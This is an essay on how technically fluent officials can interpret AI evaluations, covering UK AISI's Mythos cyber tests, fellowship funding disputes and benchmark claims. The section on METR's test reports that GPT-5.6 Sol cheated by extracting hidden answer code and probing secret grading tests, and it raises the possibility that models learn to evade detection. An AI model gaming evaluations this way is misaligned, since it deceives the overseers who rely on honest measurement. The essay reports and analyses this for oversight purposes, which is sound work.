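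Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up AI safety institutes. Smaller institutes might learn from METR, which has only about 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of models that act on their own. Gardhouse and colleagues mention its size to show how badly the AI Office needs more experts. METR's example also suggests that a small institute can do useful work if it sticks to one kind of risk. An institute that tried to cover chemistry, cyberattacks and persuasion with 30 people would probably have to trust the developers on most of them.

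### What UK AISI found when it tested Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In its system card, Anthropic called the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" and reported that it could find previously unknown flaws in real software and, in many cases, write working attacks that used them.

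The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, published its own results six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

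The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

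With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The exact rate matters less than the fact that a model could now finish, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. On a real network, though, failed attempts may set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for steps that would have triggered an alert. UK AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

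This supported Anthropic's general claim that Mythos was much better than earlier models at cyberattacks. It gave less support to the more striking claim about unknown flaws in real software, because UK AISI's published results came from challenges and networks built for testing. UK AISI planned to study later how AI finds weaknesses in real systems. An official who asked whether the government had checked Anthropic's claims should have been told that it had checked some of them.

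She could also have counted the same evidence twice. Anthropic's system card includes results from unnamed outside testers, who found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The testers were probably UK AISI, whose own description is very similar, although Anthropic estimates that the attack would take an expert "over 10 hours" and UK AISI estimates 20. If so, UK AISI's report does not independently confirm the system card, because both describe the same testing.

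Mythos could not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic treated this as a limit on how much the model had improved. UK AISI was more cautious, pointing out that Mythos had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment, so the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

That caution proved justified within weeks. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos, tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but completing Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, is harder to put down to luck. An official who had told her minister in April that AI could not manage industrial systems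 would already have had to correct her advice.

### What ministers and regulators told businesses

Two days after UK AISI published its April results, two ministers wrote to business leaders about them. In *AI cyber threats*, the ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for government warnings. The following week, Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, asking them to assess the risks from advanced models and protect themselves accordingly (*Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black, 2026). In May the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on advanced models in general.

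| Who | How they described the models | Did they mention that UK AISI's network was undefended? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Mythos is "a step up over previous frontier models" | Yes, at length |
| Kendall and Jarvis | Mythos is "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models | No |
| Black | Mythos is "incrementally more capable in terms of exploitation of vulnerabilities" | No, but she linked to UK AISI's account |
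| FCA and others | Current models are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" | No |

The two letters describe the same evaluation with nearly opposite words, "substantially" and "incrementally". UK AISI used neither. It reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag challenges, which fits Black's "incrementally", and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, which fits the ministers' "substantially". A company that received both letters would have had to read UK AISI's original report to learn that the two words fit different tests.

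The financial authorities claimed more than UK AISI's published results show. UK AISI had estimated how long its range would take a human expert, but its published results do not include a direct test of experts against Mythos on that range. The authorities may have had other evidence, including secret evidence. A bank's security chief could reasonably have asked them which practitioners and tasks they meant.

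The ministers also changed a number, writing that, in UK AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. UK AISI's May account explains that the doubling refers to the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. The tasks come from a narrow set of self-contained exercises, and UK AISI limits how much text a model can process on each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, could complete tasks that took an expert 16 minutes.

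A business leader who read only the letter might think that AI was getting twice as good at everything, or that attacks were becoming twice as damaging. Rounding the doubling time down from 4.7 months to four also raised the implied yearly growth from about sixfold to eightfold.

The ministers may have had a newer estimate, because Mythos was well above the earlier trend. But UK AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun, and that its curve was not a prediction. The ministers told businesses that "the trajectory is clear". UK AISI was confident that the models were improving quickly but much less certain of the rate, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

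These changes hardly matter to a small company, which should install updates and control who can log in whether the doubling time is four months or five. UK AISI's report gave similar advice, and its result applied most directly to companies with weak defences. The ministers added practical steps, without which few business leaders would have known what to do with a score on The Last Ones.

The missing caveat mattered more for a large bank, because it already has people watching its network and UK AISI did not know whether Mythos could get past them. A week after the ministers' letter, a group convened by the Bank of England discussed Mythos and concluded that the financial industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). UK AISI's evaluation could not support that conclusion either, because it had not tested a defended network.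 The security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, according to The Record.

The ministers could have kept the caveat in two sentences: "In tests on a simulated company network with no defenders, the model took full control in three of ten attempts. We do not yet know whether it could do this on a well-defended network." A technically fluent official could have written that without being able to run the test. She would only have needed to understand that a result from a network with no defenders might not hold on a well-defended one.

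### Who explains the results

Someone who knows both the evaluators and the ministers can catch such mistakes before a letter goes out. Jade Leung, for example, was UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time, after leading a team at OpenAI. In September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

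However, one adviser cannot check every letter from every regulator. Black's letter came from Ofcom, and the financial statement involved three bodies, each with its own officials. UK AISI could ask officials who want to quote one of its results to first send the passage to the evaluator who ran the test. The check would take the evaluator a few minutes, and officials who went through it several times would begin to learn which details matter. With little effort, generalists would get some of the regular conversation from which fluency develops.

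UK AISI also has policy and strategy staff, and technical candidates meet non-technical colleagues during their interviews. Policy staff who share an office with evaluators can ask small questions as they come up, and probably learn more that way than from a formal briefing. When they move to another department, they keep some of that understanding and know whom to call.

The AI Security Institute's leaders also write to the prime minister. De Zoete and Burnikell published one such letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on the institute's website. An MP's staff can then compare what the evaluators told the prime minister with what the government later tells the public.

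In the United States, CAISI's researchers brief officials as part of their job, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. The centre is also said to have started reporting informally to the White House. Anyone can see that the British ministers' letter left out a caveat, because UK AISI's report is public. If an American official left one out of a summary of CAISI's work, even a technically fluent congressional aide would have nothing to check the summary against.

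### Whether researchers keep their skills, and whether they stay

Harry Collins's knowledge of gravitational waves went out of date when he stopped spending time with physicists. Evaluators' knowledge is less likely to go out of date, because they work on new models every few months. They can also keep publishing. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, announced that its study of how AI models persuade people had appeared in *Science*. Its red team has published new attack methods that other researchers can examine and criticise.

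Researchers may lose other skills at an institute. Someone who trained large models at a company will rarely do so at an institute that tests other organisations' models, so after a few years she may know less about how companies train them. That would matter if she had to judge a developer's claim that a new training method had made its model safer. It would matter much less for running a cyber range, which mainly requires building the network and reading the records of failed attempts, skills she practises every week.

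An evaluator's knowledge also depends on access to the newest models, which UK AISI gets through voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the institute wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The following month a minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A good evaluator would keep her skills during a few months without access, but newer models might make some of her tests too easy to be useful.

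Much less is known about how long researchers stay. UK AISI's headcount doesn't show whether the same people have stayed or new ones have replaced them. The Civil Service Commission describes exceptions as a way to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so some of the people UK AISI hired this way may later have to compete for their jobs or leave. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell have replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, and in October 2026 the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the research director post. That could mean a departure or an expansion, and leadership changes are weak evidence of how long engineers stay.

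Some turnover is useful. A researcher who has just left a developer knows how its teams test models now, and one who leaves UK AISI for a regulator may be the first person there who can read a system card properly. An institute loses the most when a researcher leaves before a colleague has learned what she never wrote down. An institute that relies on two-year tours could have each newcomer run tests for a few months alongside the person she will replace. It would have to pay two salaries for one job during those months, which UK AISI can afford more easily than CAISI.

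## Funders, former employers and political control

The specialists who teach people machine learning also teach them which results to trust and, usually, which dangers to take seriously. An aide who spends a year among researchers worried about human extinction will probably hear less about biased hiring software than one who spends it among researchers who study discrimination. Both aides might ask a company good questions about its harness and still give a senator very different advice about what to regulate first.

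Collins, Evans and Weinel distinguish technical questions from political ones. By that distinction, how often a model's safeguards fail is a technical question, while how much Congress should worry about a rare disaster compared with a common, smaller harm is mostly a political one, on which a specialist's opinion deserves no extra weight. An office with only one technical adviser may not notice when she moves from explaining failures to judging which risks matter most.

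Some critics go further and argue that rich donors use fellowships to steer policy. They often treat three claims as one: that the funder chooses the people, that the people share a view, and that their view changes policy. Any of these could be true without the others. Showing that a funder chose the fellows requires the selection records, including who marked the applications and whether the funder saw them. Showing that fellows share a view requires surveying them when they arrive and leave, along with the applicants the programme rejected. An effect on policy is the hardest to show, because the office might have done the same thing anyway. Showing it requires drafts and memos that trace a provision to the fellow, or a comparison with similar offices that had no fellow.

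### The dispute over Horizon

Most of this argument has been about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

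Three senators were leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30m in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

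Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and said candidates need not share any particular worldview.

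The document suggests that the first round of recruitment favoured people who already shared the funder's concerns. A funder can influence who applies through the wording of a notice, because someone who thinks catastrophic risks are science fiction is less likely to answer one that mentions them. The document does not show that Open Philanthropy picked individuals.

There is less evidence about what the fellows believe. A person close to Horizon, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, said the fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism. Some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Fellows might also have a good reason to agree with one another, if their technical work has shown them something worrying. But other specialists disagree with them. Deborah Raji,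 an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that attention to extinction risk could distract legislators from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. An office that had heard only from fellows worried about catastrophe could easily overestimate how much specialists agree.

The Examiner cites limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support, as evidence of an effect on policy. One Horizon fellow worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

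This is weak evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, so a fellow there would be expected to work on them. National security hawks also want these limits, and Banks might well have introduced the same bill without a fellow. The offices that replied to Bordelon in 2023 said much the same about their own fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson, for example, said that the senator made the decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellow. An office would probably say this whether or not it was true, so the replies are weak evidence too.

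It is also hard to tell which policies would benefit the funder, so a fellow who wanted to please it would have had trouble deciding whether to support licensing. Raji thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those two companies most, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing.

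### Senator Cruz's letters and the released documents

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In a committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he accused large technology companies of influencing policy from the inside. But companies cannot lend staff under the Act, and the donors Cruz named were two individuals, Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, but he may want quite different rules from the ones Facebook wants.

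Cruz had a better point about disclosure. He noted in his letter to the Commerce Department that agencies do not have to report these staff loans to the government's central personnel office (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)), so outsiders can't easily count them. He asked the department to list everyone on loan, with their duties and the written agreement for each. The list would show which organisations had lent the staff, though not whether donors had changed any policy.

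The Washington Examiner later obtained some records of this kind under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is about Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that received $97m from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, before Horizon existed. Jason Matheny, the centre's founder, joined the White House in 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan, one of the centre's senior researchers, on loan. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports.

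According to the documents, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he served and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donor was not covering his salary. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Anthropic urged the government to keep the export limits, but only in 2025, after Buchanan had helped create them. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

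The case shows how a donor can have influence without giving instructions. Matheny needed an expert and hired one he knew, from a think tank that had grown almost entirely on one foundation's money. If a different donor had funded a different think tank, the White House might have hired someone with other priorities.

### Who may pay for a fellow

TechCongress accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder may provide more than 20% of its budget. It says funders do not influence which fellows it selects or where they work. Horizon does not take corporate money either, according to fundsforNGOs. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns away donors who want to influence specific policies.

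But Horizon has depended much more on one couple. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8m in 2023. Under TechCongress's limit, Horizon would have needed a budget of $59m to accept that much in one year, or almost $12m a year if the gift were spread over five years. It spent $2.66m in its first year as an independent organisation.

AAAS also places AI fellows in Congress. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together provided about 35% of the funds for one group of these fellows, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Those companies have a more direct interest in AI rules than Moskovitz does, but no single company could have closed the programme by withdrawing its money.

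A limit like TechCongress's protects a programme from having to please one donor. It may also keep the programme small. TechCongress places fewer than half as many people a year as Horizon now does. The programmes are not completely separate, either. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile on a nonprofit-data site, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

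Tax filings don't always identify the original donor. Horizon's two largest grants in 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5m) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4m), according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage accounts for other donors, whose names need not appear in the filings. The filing lists the larger grant's purpose as "health".

Stretton would bar fellows from any subject on which their funder has specific policy interests. This rule would keep most of Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI, the subject offices want them for. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would take little effort, and it would help an office know where to look for a second opinion. The office could also ask the fellow which researcher disagrees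 with her most convincingly, and call that person.

### Hiring from the companies

A former employer can influence an official much as a funder can. The AI Security Institute says that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. The British government preferred experience to distance from the industry when it chose them.

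Experience inside a company is valuable because system cards leave out much of what developers know about their tests. A former employee may know which results a team tends to omit and who decides. But she may also trust her old colleagues too readily, own shares in the company or hope to go back. Zwetsloot pointed out that some people leave AI companies highly critical of them, so a former employee could be biased for or against the company.

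UK AISI has not obviously been lenient towards its leaders' former employers. For instance, its quick success in getting past OpenAI's safeguards became public. This is mildly reassuring, although outsiders can't see what the institute chose not to test. The institute also relies on developers to give it access to new models voluntarily, which may give it a stronger reason for tact than old friendships do.

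Ethics rules deal with some of these conflicts. In the United States, a criminal statute bars executive branch officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. A separate rule generally bars them from matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave it, unless their agency decides it needs them. Congressional staff come under House and Senate ethics rules instead. In Britain, civil servants must declare shares and business interests that their work could benefit, and follow their department's instructions about them.

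These rules work best for money and recent jobs. An official can sell her shares or let a colleague handle her old employer's model, but she can't recuse herself from a general belief about which risks matter. When an institution lends an official to the government, the American statute treats the institution's finances as the official's own, but not the finances of its donors. In Buchanan's case, it would have covered Georgetown's finances but not Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

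### Why Collin Burns lost his job

In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a vaguer explanation from the Commerce Department, which thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction.

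Burns had a conflict of interest because he had come to CAISI from Anthropic, and he would probably have had to leave decisions about Anthropic's models to someone else for a year. This would be a minor inconvenience for a junior evaluator, but it would have taken away an important part of the director's job, because CAISI is a small centre that tests models from only a handful of leading companies.

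But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports mention only Anthropic as a problem. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. If the Post's account is right, the White House was probably more worried about Burns's connection to a political opponent than about conflicts of interest in general.

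An ethics rule would at least have told Burns in advance what he had to give up. If CAISI can dismiss people because the president has fallen out with their former employer, researchers at every large AI company have to guess whether their own employer will be out of favour next year. Some of the best candidates will probably stay in their current jobs, and CAISI already has trouble competing for them on pay.

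### CAISI and the White House

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) quoted two former officials who said that the White House had recently become more closely involved in the centre's work. Staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or withhold the centre's findings to please technology companies.

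The centre had stopped publishing its evaluations months before. A letter from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, shows that he was asking about this in June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), two months before the questions from Congress that the Associated Press mentions. Earlier in June, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

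Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help other attackers. Budd agreed that the NSA should be involved, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He praised CAISI for evaluating the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and warning American businesses about their security flaws. Any administration would find it easy to publish those findings, but publishing a bad result about an American company whose executives had just visited the president would take more independence.

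Others told the Associated Press that working more closely with the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre had not become influential by keeping its distance. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across the government, but CAISI was not among the participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

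People with little background in AI were also making major decisions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how the Treasury secretary's worries about Anthropic's Mythos model reached Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, who did not usually handle AI policy. An evaluator involved in those discussions could have told them what the tests of Mythos did and did not show.

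UK AISI is also close to its government, but it kept publishing, so outsiders could compare its findings with ministers' statements. CAISI could get some of the same protection without revealing secrets by sending each evaluation to the relevant congressional committees at the same time as to the White House. Committee staff with security clearances could then check whether a later public summary left out something important.

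### What companies spend

Without fellows or a trusted institute, most offices would depend even more on what companies tell them. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5m on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's figures. Most of that came from Meta and Google, which also lobby on subjects other than AI. Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, counted $50m from technology companies in the first nine months of that year, according to Quartz.

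Critics are right to treat Horizon's funding as substantial. The grants that Grantable lists for 2024 total at least $11.4m, nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025, though only about a quarter of what Meta and Google spent.

But the lobbying totals leave out much of what the industry spends on influence. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes a nonprofit that has many industry lobbyists as members and took senior aides to visit companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. Some of these aides worked for legislators who were drafting AI rules, and the companies wanted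 Congress to block state regulation.

Companies and investors also spend on elections. Groups affiliated with Public First, one side of a contest that mirrors the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, had put $16.6m into congressional races by June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). An aide whose boss faces such a campaign may hesitate to recommend a bill, however well she understands the technology.

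A dollar spent on a fellow probably influences an office more than a dollar spent on a lobbyist. The lobbyist visits for an hour and everyone knows who pays her, while the fellow works with the staff all year and earns their trust. But the staff can check the fellow's advice over many months, overrule it and ask her to argue the other side, and her job does not depend on a company's profits. An office that hears from both can use the fellow to question the company and occasionally use the company's engineers to question the fellow.

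Sludge could report on the trips because aides must disclose travel that outsiders pay for. If agencies also had to disclose which staff are on loan, who lends them, and the lender's largest donors, critics and defenders of these arrangements could at least argue from the same information.

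## Claims that a fluent official can check

Officials can check many claims about AI models without running tests, because developers and outside testers publish more detail than most people read. It helps to ask the same six questions about each claim: what the testers measured, what set-up they used, what baseline they compared the results with, what they counted as success, who ran and scored the test, and what they left out. Anyone who knows the vocabulary can ask these questions, but some of the answers are hard to judge without fluency.

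| Question | What an official can do with the vocabulary | What she needs fluency for |
|---|---|---|
| What did they measure? | Look up the definition | Noticing that a claim goes further than the definition |
| With what set-up? | Find the harness and settings | Deciding which set-up is closest to the use she is worried about |
| Against what baseline? | Check that both numbers come from the same test | Seeing which side an odd baseline favours |
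| What counted as success? | Find the scoring rule | Thinking of ways to satisfy the rule without doing the task |
| Who ran and scored it? | Read who did the work, who paid and who could block publication | Knowing what evidence would make up for a biased scorer |
| What did they leave out? | Read the limits that the testers admit | Thinking of limits that they do not mention |

An official who knows only the vocabulary can nearly always find out who ran a test and can usually check the baseline. Fluency matters most for judging how the test was scored and what it left out. When UK AISI tested Mythos, it warned that its simulated network had no defenders. Any careful reader could have repeated that warning, but a fluent one would have asked about defenders even without it.

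### Astra's two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, where players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives both that score and another of 62.7%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, like a player who has to forget everything after each move except what is in her notebook. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

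| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

An official who knows what a harness is can see from this table that the two headline scores come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses is smallest at "max" and largest at "low", and ARC Prize's costs were lower with OpenAI's features at every level. The 99.9% is also the highest of six close scores, so its last point or two may be due to luck.

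A fluent official would also wonder why, in the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Scores may vary a lot between runs, or the setting may change what the model writes in its notes. Before relying on any one score, she would ask how many times ARC Prize ran each setting.

She would also have to decide which harness matters for her purpose. OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed about this in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the harness had lowered the model's score. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair.

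An official who wants to know which company has the better model should use the standard harness, where Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. The score with OpenAI's features is more useful for judging what customers could do with Astra, because they can use those features too.

To compare Astra with people, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves on each level among those who finished it. Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels, but only in the harness with OpenAI's features, so that result does not belong with the 62.7% figure. Leaving out the people who gave up probably lowers the human median, which makes it harder for Astra to beat. An official who dismissed the result because of that omission would therefore be mistaken.

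The English version of OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on "our human action-efficiency baseline". In the Japanese version, Kamradt says OpenAI set the baseline. A Japanese diplomat who relied on the translation would think the company had chosen its own standard.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. A minister could infer little from even a 99.9% score about whether Astra could run a payroll or break into a bank.

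### A test that the model cheated on

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it isn't how long a model can keep running. An aide who confuses the two could tell a senator that a model with an 11-hour horizon can work unattended for 11 hours.

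Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that METR would use to mark its work. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
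|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A reader who knows the vocabulary can see from METR's summary that METR considers none of these estimates robust. The estimates also aren't equally good answers to one question, so she would be wrong to report that the answer lies between 11 and 270 hours.

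A model that cheats to get the answer to a long task has not shown that it can do the work, so the highest estimate mostly reflects how easy the tests were to cheat. The lowest may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it could not cheat. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore depend on extending a trend to tasks much longer than any the model attempted.

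A fluent official would also notice that the lowest estimate may be too high, because any cheating METR missed counts as success. She would ask how METR had looked for cheating, and whether anyone had closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR also thinks that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a later model might score better just because somebody had rewritten the instructions.

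An official needs no technical knowledge to find out who controlled the test. METR ran it under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says these staff checked only for confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

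METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. An aide who wrote that METR had "independently confirmed" this conclusion would wrongly imply that a second source had verified OpenAI's scores.

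Officials without much contact with evaluators might also misread METR's view of the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much bad behaviour, because OpenAI would probably detect worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If a company announces that its next model cheats half as often, an official should ask whether the testers are still as good at catching cheating.

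### What Claude "leads" at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic said its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as information that would help the public see how far AI is building its successors.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the technical meaning of "leads". Anthropic used a 0-to-5 scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, or "leads", it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. An official who looked up this definition would know not to tell her minister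 that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

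A fluent official would ask what the 26% is a percentage of. If all 378 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories, and formatting charts might count as much as designing a training run. If Anthropic weighted the categories by the hours people spend on them, tasks Claude had taken over would count for less as people spent less time on them. Either method could be reasonable, but they would produce different percentages.

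The comparison with February uses a task list made in July, which may leave out work that people did in February and had since stopped doing. A sudden rise can also come from a modest improvement in Claude, if many tasks were just below level 4 in February and moved just above it.

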